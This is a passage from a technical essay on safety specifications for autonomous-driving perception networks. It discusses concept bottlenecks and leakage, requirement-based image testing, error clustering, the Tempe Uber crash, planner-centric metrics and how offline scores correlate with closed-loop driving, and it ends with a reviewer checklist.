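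A better choice of concepts can prevent some of these mistakes. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, count how many concepts separate each pair of signs. Yield signs differ from most warning signs by only one of the original concepts, the symbol, but they point downwards and warning signs point upwards. Replacing "triangular" with one concept for each direction raises the difference to three. If the model then gets one concept wrong, a rule that picks the class with the closest list of concepts no longer confuses the two.

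This solves only part of the Roadwork problem. If the model misses the construction symbol, the remaining list is equally close to 14 different warning signs. The car won't mistake the sign for Yield, but it may still not hand over control.

Heidemann and colleagues train a separate network for each concept, so engineers can improve one without retraining the others. Adding images of other countries' traffic signs raised the average accuracy of each of the four concepts they tried, for example from 91.1% to 95.5% for the exclamation mark on the General Caution sign. Overall accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%.

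### Leakage

A serious objection to concept bottlenecks is that the score the model gives each concept, between 0 and 1, can contain information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model must separate equal numbers of trucks and buses using a single concept, "has wheels". Both have wheels, so the concept's true value allows no better than 50% accuracy. But the model might score every vehicle above 0.9 on the concept, with 90% of trucks and only 10% of buses above 0.95, perhaps because truck wheels are easier to see. The second part of the model can then label everything above 0.95 a truck and everything else a bus, and be right 90% of the time.

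We can measure the leak as the information the score gives about the class beyond what the true concept gives. Here the true concept gives none, and knowing whether the score is above or below 0.95 gives 1 + 0.9·log₂0.9 + 0.1·log₂0.1 = 0.53 bits, out of the one bit needed to separate two equally common classes.

An engineer who reads "has wheels: 0.97" next to the label "truck" finds the explanation sensible, but the model's decision depended on how visible the wheels were. If evening light lowers every score by 0.05, the model still detects wheels on every vehicle and passes any requirement on that concept, but it labels most of the trucks as buses.

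According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, Koh's team got the best accuracy by passing raw scores to the second part of the model, and two 2021 studies, by Mahinpei and colleagues and by Margeloiu and colleagues, then reported that such scores transmit unintended information. Some of a bottleneck model's accuracy may therefore come from information outside its concepts.

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which reduces the truck-and-bus model's accuracy to 50%. Costa de Araujo and colleagues do this and suspect that it partly explains their model's lower accuracy. Other researchers add unnamed variables to the model for the information that the concepts don't cover. The concept scores then don't have to encode that information, but the predicted class depends partly on variables that nobody can interpret.

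Even when concepts are rounded to yes or no, mistakes in them can still carry information about the class. The traffic-sign model's 43 concepts allow almost 9 trillion combinations for only 43 classes, and the second part of the model learned from predicted concepts, mistakes included. It could therefore learn that a certain mistake usually accompanies a certain sign. For 57 of the 12,630 test images, the model got at least one concept wrong but the class right. In one of these, it reported a red border that wasn't there and still chose the correct class, End of Speed Limit. The remaining concepts may have been enough to identify the sign. The model also chose the right class for all 12,288 images in which every concept was right, so it doesn't seem to depend much on mistakes.

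The drop in accuracy when engineers round the scores can be a misleading measure of leakage, as the modular traffic-sign model shows. With the closest-list rule, Heidemann and colleagues got 97.66% from raw scores and 96.01% from rounded ones. That rule has no trained part that could learn a hidden code, so the difference probably reflects ordinary confidence. If the construction symbol scores 0.4 and every other symbol scores near zero, rounding produces the 14-way tie, whereas the rule picks Roadwork from the raw scores. Treating 0.4 as weak evidence of a construction symbol fits the concept's name.

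### Changing what should not matter

Concepts can also help engineers test a network that has no bottleneck. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose SemaLens, a set of tools that use vision-language models to monitor a vision system, measure which concepts a set of test images covers, and help explain errors. Another tool would generate test images from a written requirement.

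Mavridou and colleagues use the example of a NASA rover that must eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. A language model helps turn the English requirement into temporal logic, and CLIP then compares each camera image with captions for "on path" and "cone encounter". A statement counts as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. The monitor reports success from the third image on. Their proposal has only this one illustration, and they report no error rates. The check also differs slightly from the original requirement, since an image that resembles a caption about a cone doesn't prove that the rover has reached one.

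Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) go further in *SeFaR* and report results. Their requirements have the form "if the scene has property A, the output must have property B". They start with images on which the network meets the requirement, change something that should make no difference, and check whether the network still meets it. For example, a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane, whatever that vehicle's colour.

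Experts first arrange the irrelevant features in a tree, with "vehicle in front" at the top, "colour" and "type" below it, and particular colours and types below those. An image-editing model changes one feature and should leave the rest of the scene unchanged. A vision-language model then compares the failed images with the originals and describes what changed, and the software groups similar descriptions. The next round concentrates on the features that caused failures. This can reveal features the experts didn't list, such as the colour teal, whereas a search for weak spots along named dimensions covers only those on the list.

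The tests covered a simulated car, a NASA rover on a campus and a network that finds rocks in pictures from Mars. Each feature had 1,000 test images, made by editing 100 originals ten times each.

| Change | Requirement | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead becomes green | Do not accelerate | 39.7% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes blue | Do not accelerate | 11.3% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes a truck | Do not accelerate | 10.5% |
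| Vehicle ahead becomes a green truck | Do not accelerate | 25.5% |
| Different lighting | Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | 29.1% |
| Different lighting and traffic-light pole | Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | 51.3% |
| Dust storm on Mars | Detect big rocks | 2.4% |

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This average excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that had no failures in the first round, so the failure rate across all the combinations tried would be lower.

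An edit can also destroy the condition the requirement depends on, for example by removing the green light. Learned classifiers labeled 93.4% of the edited images as still meeting the condition. Mozumder and colleagues inspected examples from the worst group and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict. Even if every image the classifiers rejected were among the failures, roughly 10% of the remaining tests would still have failed.

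Using learned models is safer here than using CLIP in a proof, because they only produce and describe the pictures. An engineer who doubts a failure can look at the picture and run the network again. The experts' judgement of what is irrelevant matters more. For example, if the requirement concerned passing a stopped school bus, changing the type of vehicle would change the correct answer.

### Letting human eyesight set the tolerance

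These tests show whether a change affects the network, but not how large a change it should tolerate. For blur, frost or poor contrast, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases that limit on human performance, so a change that doesn't affect people's performance shouldn't affect the network's.

They need a common scale for such different changes, and use

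Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that is 1 for an image as good as the original. If people can't see the change, or if it improves the image, Δv is zero.

About 2,000 online participants looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five people judging each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The team sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people did significantly worse. With frost, accuracy began to fall at a Δv of 0.84 and people began to change their answers at 0.91, and each of these limits leads to a requirement.

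- Correctness preservation: over frosted images with Δv up to 0.84, the network must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- Prediction preservation: over frosted images with Δv up to 0.91, the network must keep its original label at least as often as it does on barely altered images. Testers can check this without knowing the correct labels.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but they often missed by small margins. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.57% to 99.07% on images with frost.

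The test is also very strict. It requires the average fall in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations to be zero or less. For ResNet50 with random noise added to the images, the standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so the network would have had to be about one point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Its accuracy on clean images was already 99.53%, so it would have needed more than 100% on noisy ones. Larger batches of test images would reduce this margin. ResNet50's accuracy did fall by 0.45 points with noise, but some of the other networks preserved their labels slightly better than the target and still failed.

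Both requirements compare a network's results on altered images with its own results on the originals. A network that recognises only 60% of cars, with or without frost, preserves correctness despite its low accuracy, so engineers also need an ordinary accuracy requirement.

The limits apply only to images similar to those tested. For CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The limits also depend on how long participants saw each image, which was a fifth of a second. A driver can look for longer and would probably tolerate more frost, so the limits may be too lenient for a car.

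## Whether the summary keeps the information that safety depends on

A network that recognises 60% of cars, with or without frost, can pass the same frost test as one that recognises 99%. A vehicle that brakes for other cars would be much safer with the second network, so the test result omits information that safety depends on. Every short specification omits something, and engineers need a way to tell whether the omission affects safety.

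### Two models with the same summary

Suppose that the controller, the dynamics, the conditions and the system-level requirement are fixed, and only the vision model can change. Let S(h) be what a summary records about a model h, such as a pass, a score or a table of error rates. The summary preserves safety if no two models share it while one makes the system safe and the other doesn't:

if S(h₁) = S(h₂), the system is safe with h₁ exactly when it is safe with h₂

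One pair of models is enough to disprove this, as the two networks in the frost test do.

For a pass/fail test, the definition requires the system to be safe with every model that passes and unsafe with every model that fails.

A perception contract with full conformance is sufficient for safety, as Miao and colleagues say of their version, but it is not necessary. The contract covers every state in the invariant, including states the car never reaches. If LaneNet were accurate near the middle of the lane but useless more than one metre from it, it would fail the contract, yet a car that never drifted more than 30 centimetres from the middle would be safe with it. The invariant can also be stricter than the safety requirement, which is why conformance was so low at the lane centre. Hsieh and colleagues point out that assurance matters less there in practice.

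A specification can be both necessary and sufficient for safety. In the simplified taxiing model, the weakest assumption about TaxiNet holds if and only if the aircraft stays safe. A system-level requirement such as "the car stays in its lane" also separates safe models from unsafe ones, but nobody can check it on a set of labelled images.

Someone who approves cars needs the first half most, because accepting a dangerous network can kill people, while rejecting a safe one wastes time. An engineer deciding what to repair next also needs the second half, because some failures never lead to harm.

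### Averages guarantee neither half

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of frames. The first misses frames independently. The second misses ten frames in a row once every 1,000 frames. An encounter with a pedestrian lasts 100 frames, and the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses ten in a row.

The first detector misses any ten particular frames with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A run of ten misses can begin at any of the first 91 frames, so the chance of harm is at most 91 × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. The second detector begins a run at one frame in every 1,000, and the encounter ends in harm if that frame is among the first 91, so the chance of harm is 91/1,000, or about 9%.

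| Detector | Frames missed | Chance of harm in 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Misses frames independently | 1% | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Misses ten frames in a row | 1% | about 9% |
| Misses every second frame | 50% | 0 |

The third detector has a very poor average but never misses two frames in a row, so the average alone doesn't show whether a detector is safe or dangerous.

An analysis based on a confusion matrix would give the first two detectors the same chance of harm, 10⁻¹⁸, if it drew each percept independently, as the taxiing model did. For the second detector, that is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Testing on more images won't reveal the difference if the testers draw single frames at random from many drives, but testing the second detector on 32 whole encounters has a 95% chance of producing at least one run of ten misses.

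Adding one number to the summary helps a lot. If the summary also records how often a miss follows a miss, it shows 1% for the first detector and 90% for the second. For the second detector, a model built from this number and the miss rate still begins a run of misses about once in 1,000 frames, but the runs vary in length, and only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of them reach ten frames. The resulting estimate of the chance of harm is about 4%, which is less than half the true figure but, unlike 10⁻¹⁸, is clearly not negligible.

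### When scattered errors are worse

Clustered errors can be less harmful than independent ones. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly, and a user needs the same question answered correctly ten times. If the first model has an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it gets all ten tries right on only 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of the questions. If the second always gets the same 3% of questions wrong and the rest right, it succeeds on 97%.

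Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* measures this kind of reliability in large language models. It contains 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic capabilities. In one example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google's stated aim is to find out whether a model solves such a task, and close variants of it, on every try instead of just once.

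Testers could treat a pedestrian detector the same way. They could photograph each pedestrian from ten slightly different positions and count how many pedestrians the detector finds in all ten pictures, as well as how many pictures it gets right.

### A history left out: the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under the control of an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her. During those 5.6 seconds, the system would have met a requirement that limits missed objects.

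However, the label kept changing. The system predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it stopped considering the earlier positions whenever the label changed, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
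| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

She was walking from left to right across the road, and the system didn't predict this until 1.2 seconds before impact. It could use an object's observed speed to predict that the object would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it continually classified the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

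An earlier prediction could have let the SUV stop in time. Based on its recorded speeds, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, but only 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop.

A confusion matrix would have counted her wrong labels but omitted their order, which this planner depended on. If the system had reported "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" as often as it did, but in three unbroken blocks, the counts would have been the same, but it would have discarded her earlier positions only twice. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which makes the order matter less. The same vision summary can therefore be adequate for one planner and inadequate for another.

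The crash had other causes too. When the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. The system was also designed not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a collision rather than prevent it. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that the company's inadequate safety culture contributed to her distraction.

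### One dangerous miss among many good detections

A summary can record the right variable and still lose information by pooling. As we saw, the median over states hides the few cells where a car has to brake. A score that pools the objects in one image loses information in the same way.

*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for driving perception, describes a vehicle approaching an intersection. The detector misses one car, which is coming from the left and will collide with the vehicle. The F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of reports that are correct, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. With eight objects in view, a detector that misses one and makes no other errors has an F1 score of 0.93, whichever object it misses. The proposed safety score for objects falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in frame 28 as the missed car gets closer.

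This is a single scenario that illustrates the new score, and *EPSM* acknowledges that accuracy and safety correlate strongly in most scenarios. The scenario still provides a pair that the definition forbids, because a detector that missed a parked car instead would have had the same F1 score. Overlap has a similar defect, since it is the same for a box half a metre too far away as for one half a metre too near.

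Another remedy is to express each error as the braking it causes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes two such measures. One adds up the speed the vehicle loses needlessly while a phantom object persists. The other records the hardest braking that a missed object makes necessary.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must decelerate at v²/(2d) = 225/80, or about 2.8 m/s². If the detector misses the obstacle for one second, only 25 metres remain and the car needs 4.5 m/s². After two seconds it needs 11.3 m/s², which is more than most brakes can deliver. Judged by the deceleration required, twenty misses in a row are much worse than twenty scattered over a drive, even though the number of missed frames is the same.

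### Errors that change what the camera sees next

Even without averaging, information can be lost when the test images leave out the situations where networks behave differently. Suppose that two lane-keeping networks have the same 5-centimetre error on every image taken within 20 centimetres of the lane centre. Further out, the first network keeps the same error, while the second always reports that the car is centred. If the test images were recorded by a careful human driver who never left the 20-centimetre band, the two networks get identical results on every image.

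On the road, a gust of wind pushes the car 40 centimetres off-centre. With the first network, the controller steers back to the centre. With the second, it only straightens the car, which stays 40 centimetres off-centre until another gust pushes it further. The tests never included the images that result from the second network's behaviour.

Researchers call a test on recorded data open-loop because the system's output doesn't affect what it receives next. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this as the first structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. The situations in an open-loop test come from an expert's driving, while those in a closed-loop test result from the system's own driving. The survey adds that recorded traffic can't react to the system, that open-loop scores often penalise manoeuvres that differ from the expert's but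 are equally good, and that closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and simulator.

Dean and colleagues address this problem in their contract by bounding how fast errors grow with distance from the training data, and they design the controller around that bound. A summary without such a bound can't rule out the second network.

### Letting a planner judge the errors

If the importance of an error depends on what the vehicle does next, engineers can measure the error by its effect on a planner. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) train a neural network to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects detected in the last two. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is the Kullback–Leibler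 divergence between the two predictions, summed over all future time steps, so a perfect detector scores zero.

A simplified planner with two options shows how this works. With the true objects, it continues with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. A phantom directly ahead reverses these figures, so the divergence is

0.9·ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

A phantom 30 metres behind does not change the plan, so the divergence is zero. Philion and colleagues note that average precision penalises the two phantoms about equally. They also removed five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes, and PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score hardly changed.

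Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and collected 730 judgements from online workers. The workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. The researchers admit that some workers may not have understood the task. The study also measured opinions about danger rather than collisions.

PKL comes close to preserving safety when it is zero for a scene, because this planner would then behave the same with the detector's output as with the truth. But above zero, it doesn't distinguish harmless differences in behavior from dangerous ones. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead and the planner should stop with probability 0.9, but the detector misses her and the planner continues with probability 0.9. The divergence is 1.76, the same as for the unnecessary stop. Philion and colleagues also average the score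 over all scenes, which brings back the problem with the two detectors.

The planner was rough. Its best guess was on average 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes another planner-based score, but warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and that the planner must be verified first.

### How well detection scores predict collisions

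The usual scores fail on constructed examples, but this doesn't settle how much information they lose in practice. They might still predict driving performance well enough. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 lidar-based detectors, made up of eight designs, each saved after 36 and 72 hours of training. Each detector drove a simulated car with the same tracking, planning and control on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator.

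The table gives the size of the correlation between each score and two outcomes. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The two planner-based displacement measures compare the path planned from the detector's output with the path planned from the true objects.

| Offline score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
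| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Displacement at the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The ordinary scores did surprisingly well, better than the planner-based ones. Giving nearby objects more weight raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that the weighting favours defensive driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route.

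The study didn't test PKL, so the poor result for the planner-based measures doesn't refute it. Averaging may partly explain that result, because a path that is off by 1 centimetre in each of 1,000 frames has the same average displacement as one that is off by 10 metres in a single frame and perfect in the rest.

These differences are uncertain because only 16 detectors were tested. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every figure in the table. Half of the detectors were only partly trained, and it is easier to predict which of two detectors will lead to better driving when one is clearly worse. All the results come from one planner, and Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might rely on different features of the detected objects.

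The correlations seem to depend on the set-up. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, average precision had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, compared with 0.903 here. Scores like these can identify a bad detector with little effort, but a correlation measured on one system is a poor basis for setting a passing mark on another.

### Comparisons of whole driving systems

Researchers have long compared open-loop and closed-loop results for complete driving systems. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found a weak correlation between prediction error on recorded data and driving quality in simulation. The correlation was especially weak when the data came from a single forward-facing camera on an expert's drives, as in the example of the two lane-keeping networks.

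Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked whether newer scores do better. They collected published results from NAVSIM, which scores a four-second planned path against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, in which a system drives 220 short routes in CARLA among vehicles that react. These benchmarks score the planned path or the driving rather than the percepts, so the comparison tests more broadly whether offline scores retain what matters in a closed loop.

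The oldest measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, was not a reliable predictor of closed-loop driving performance. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score over seven systems. The figures in their own table give −0.14, and neither value differs significantly from zero. They also cite a study in which a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the scene, matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes.

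NAVSIM's combined score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It multiplies subscores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of subscores for progress, time to collision and comfort. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and collision avoidance alone only 0.45.

The 0.45 correlation is weak evidence of how much collision avoidance matters, because all eight systems had collision marks between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate, and the outcome was a driving score that rewards finishing the route. The system with the best collision mark, SafeDrive, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because, by their own description, the Bench2Drive rules used in this comparison count slow driving separately from the driving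 score. We would need the collision rates to know whether SafeDrive was less safe or only slower.

Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying only the marks for collisions, road-keeping and progress gave the same correlation of 0.90. So a shorter summary can rank systems as well as a longer one, at least for eight systems with nearly identical marks for comfort. But the researchers chose the formula after seeing those eight results, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

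*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) directly counts events in closed-loop driving. It compares ways of choosing which parts of an image a detector should examine, using the same camera, detector and braking controller on 155 simulated routes with three random seeds each. It reports how often the car failed to brake when the simulator's true state required it, how often it braked hard for no reason, and how many drives had a preventable collision. Missing a whole braking episode is much closer to harm than missing a frame. However, the paper cautions that the experiment measures braking behaviour and not driving safety, because the car is steered by a separate program that has no information about other vehicles.

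### What a short summary makes possible

Engineers could avoid the information loss in short summaries by testing the whole vehicle, but that takes much longer. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics card to drive one detector through the routes, and about four minutes to compute its offline scores. At those rates, testing 16 detectors with five planners would take 240 days, compared with about five hours of offline scoring.

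If a vehicle passes a whole-vehicle test with one network and one controller, that is weak evidence about how the same network will perform with a new controller. With a contract, engineers who change the controller can recompute the permitted percepts and compare the network's stored outputs with them, although they need new images if the car will now visit new states. If they retrain the network, they only need to measure its conformance again.

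A person can also review a short summary. Somebody who reads that the detector may miss a pedestrian for at most half a second can ask whether that is short enough at 50 km/h, which they could not do with a list of 10,000 simulated drives. Hsieh and colleagues argue that their summaries help explain why the system is safe and find the states where perception fails, which can guide the next version of the network and the choice of operating conditions. However, the summary has to mean what it appears to mean, and because of leakage, a named concept may not match its name.

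So losing information is acceptable if it can only cause safe networks to be rejected, not dangerous ones to be accepted. A contract with this property still protects people, but an average can let a dangerous network pass. This suggests using averages to compare designs during development and basing approval only on summaries that meet the first half of the definition. It also helps to follow the survey's advice and support any claim with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

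### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a short specification and test results can use these checks to look for two models that have the same summary but differ in safety.

- Shuffle the errors. Replay the model's recorded errors in a simulator, first in their original order and then in random order. The error rate is the same both times, so if the number of collisions changes, the specification needs a limit on runs of errors.
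- Search for the worst permitted behaviour. Let a program choose any sequence of percepts that meets the specification and try to cause a collision. If it succeeds, passing doesn't imply safety.
- Look at the failures too. Replay the percepts that broke the specification and count how many led to harm. If hardly any did, the specification may be rejecting good models.
- Split every average by distance, lighting and type of object, and ask for the worst group together with its number of images.
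- Push the vehicle off its usual path. Measure the errors half a metre from the lane centre, where a good driver's recordings contain no images.
- Follow single objects through time. Count how often each one changes its label or disappears, and ask the planner's developers what their code does when that happens.
- Change the planner. If another planner reverses the order of two detectors, the specification has to name the planner it applies to.
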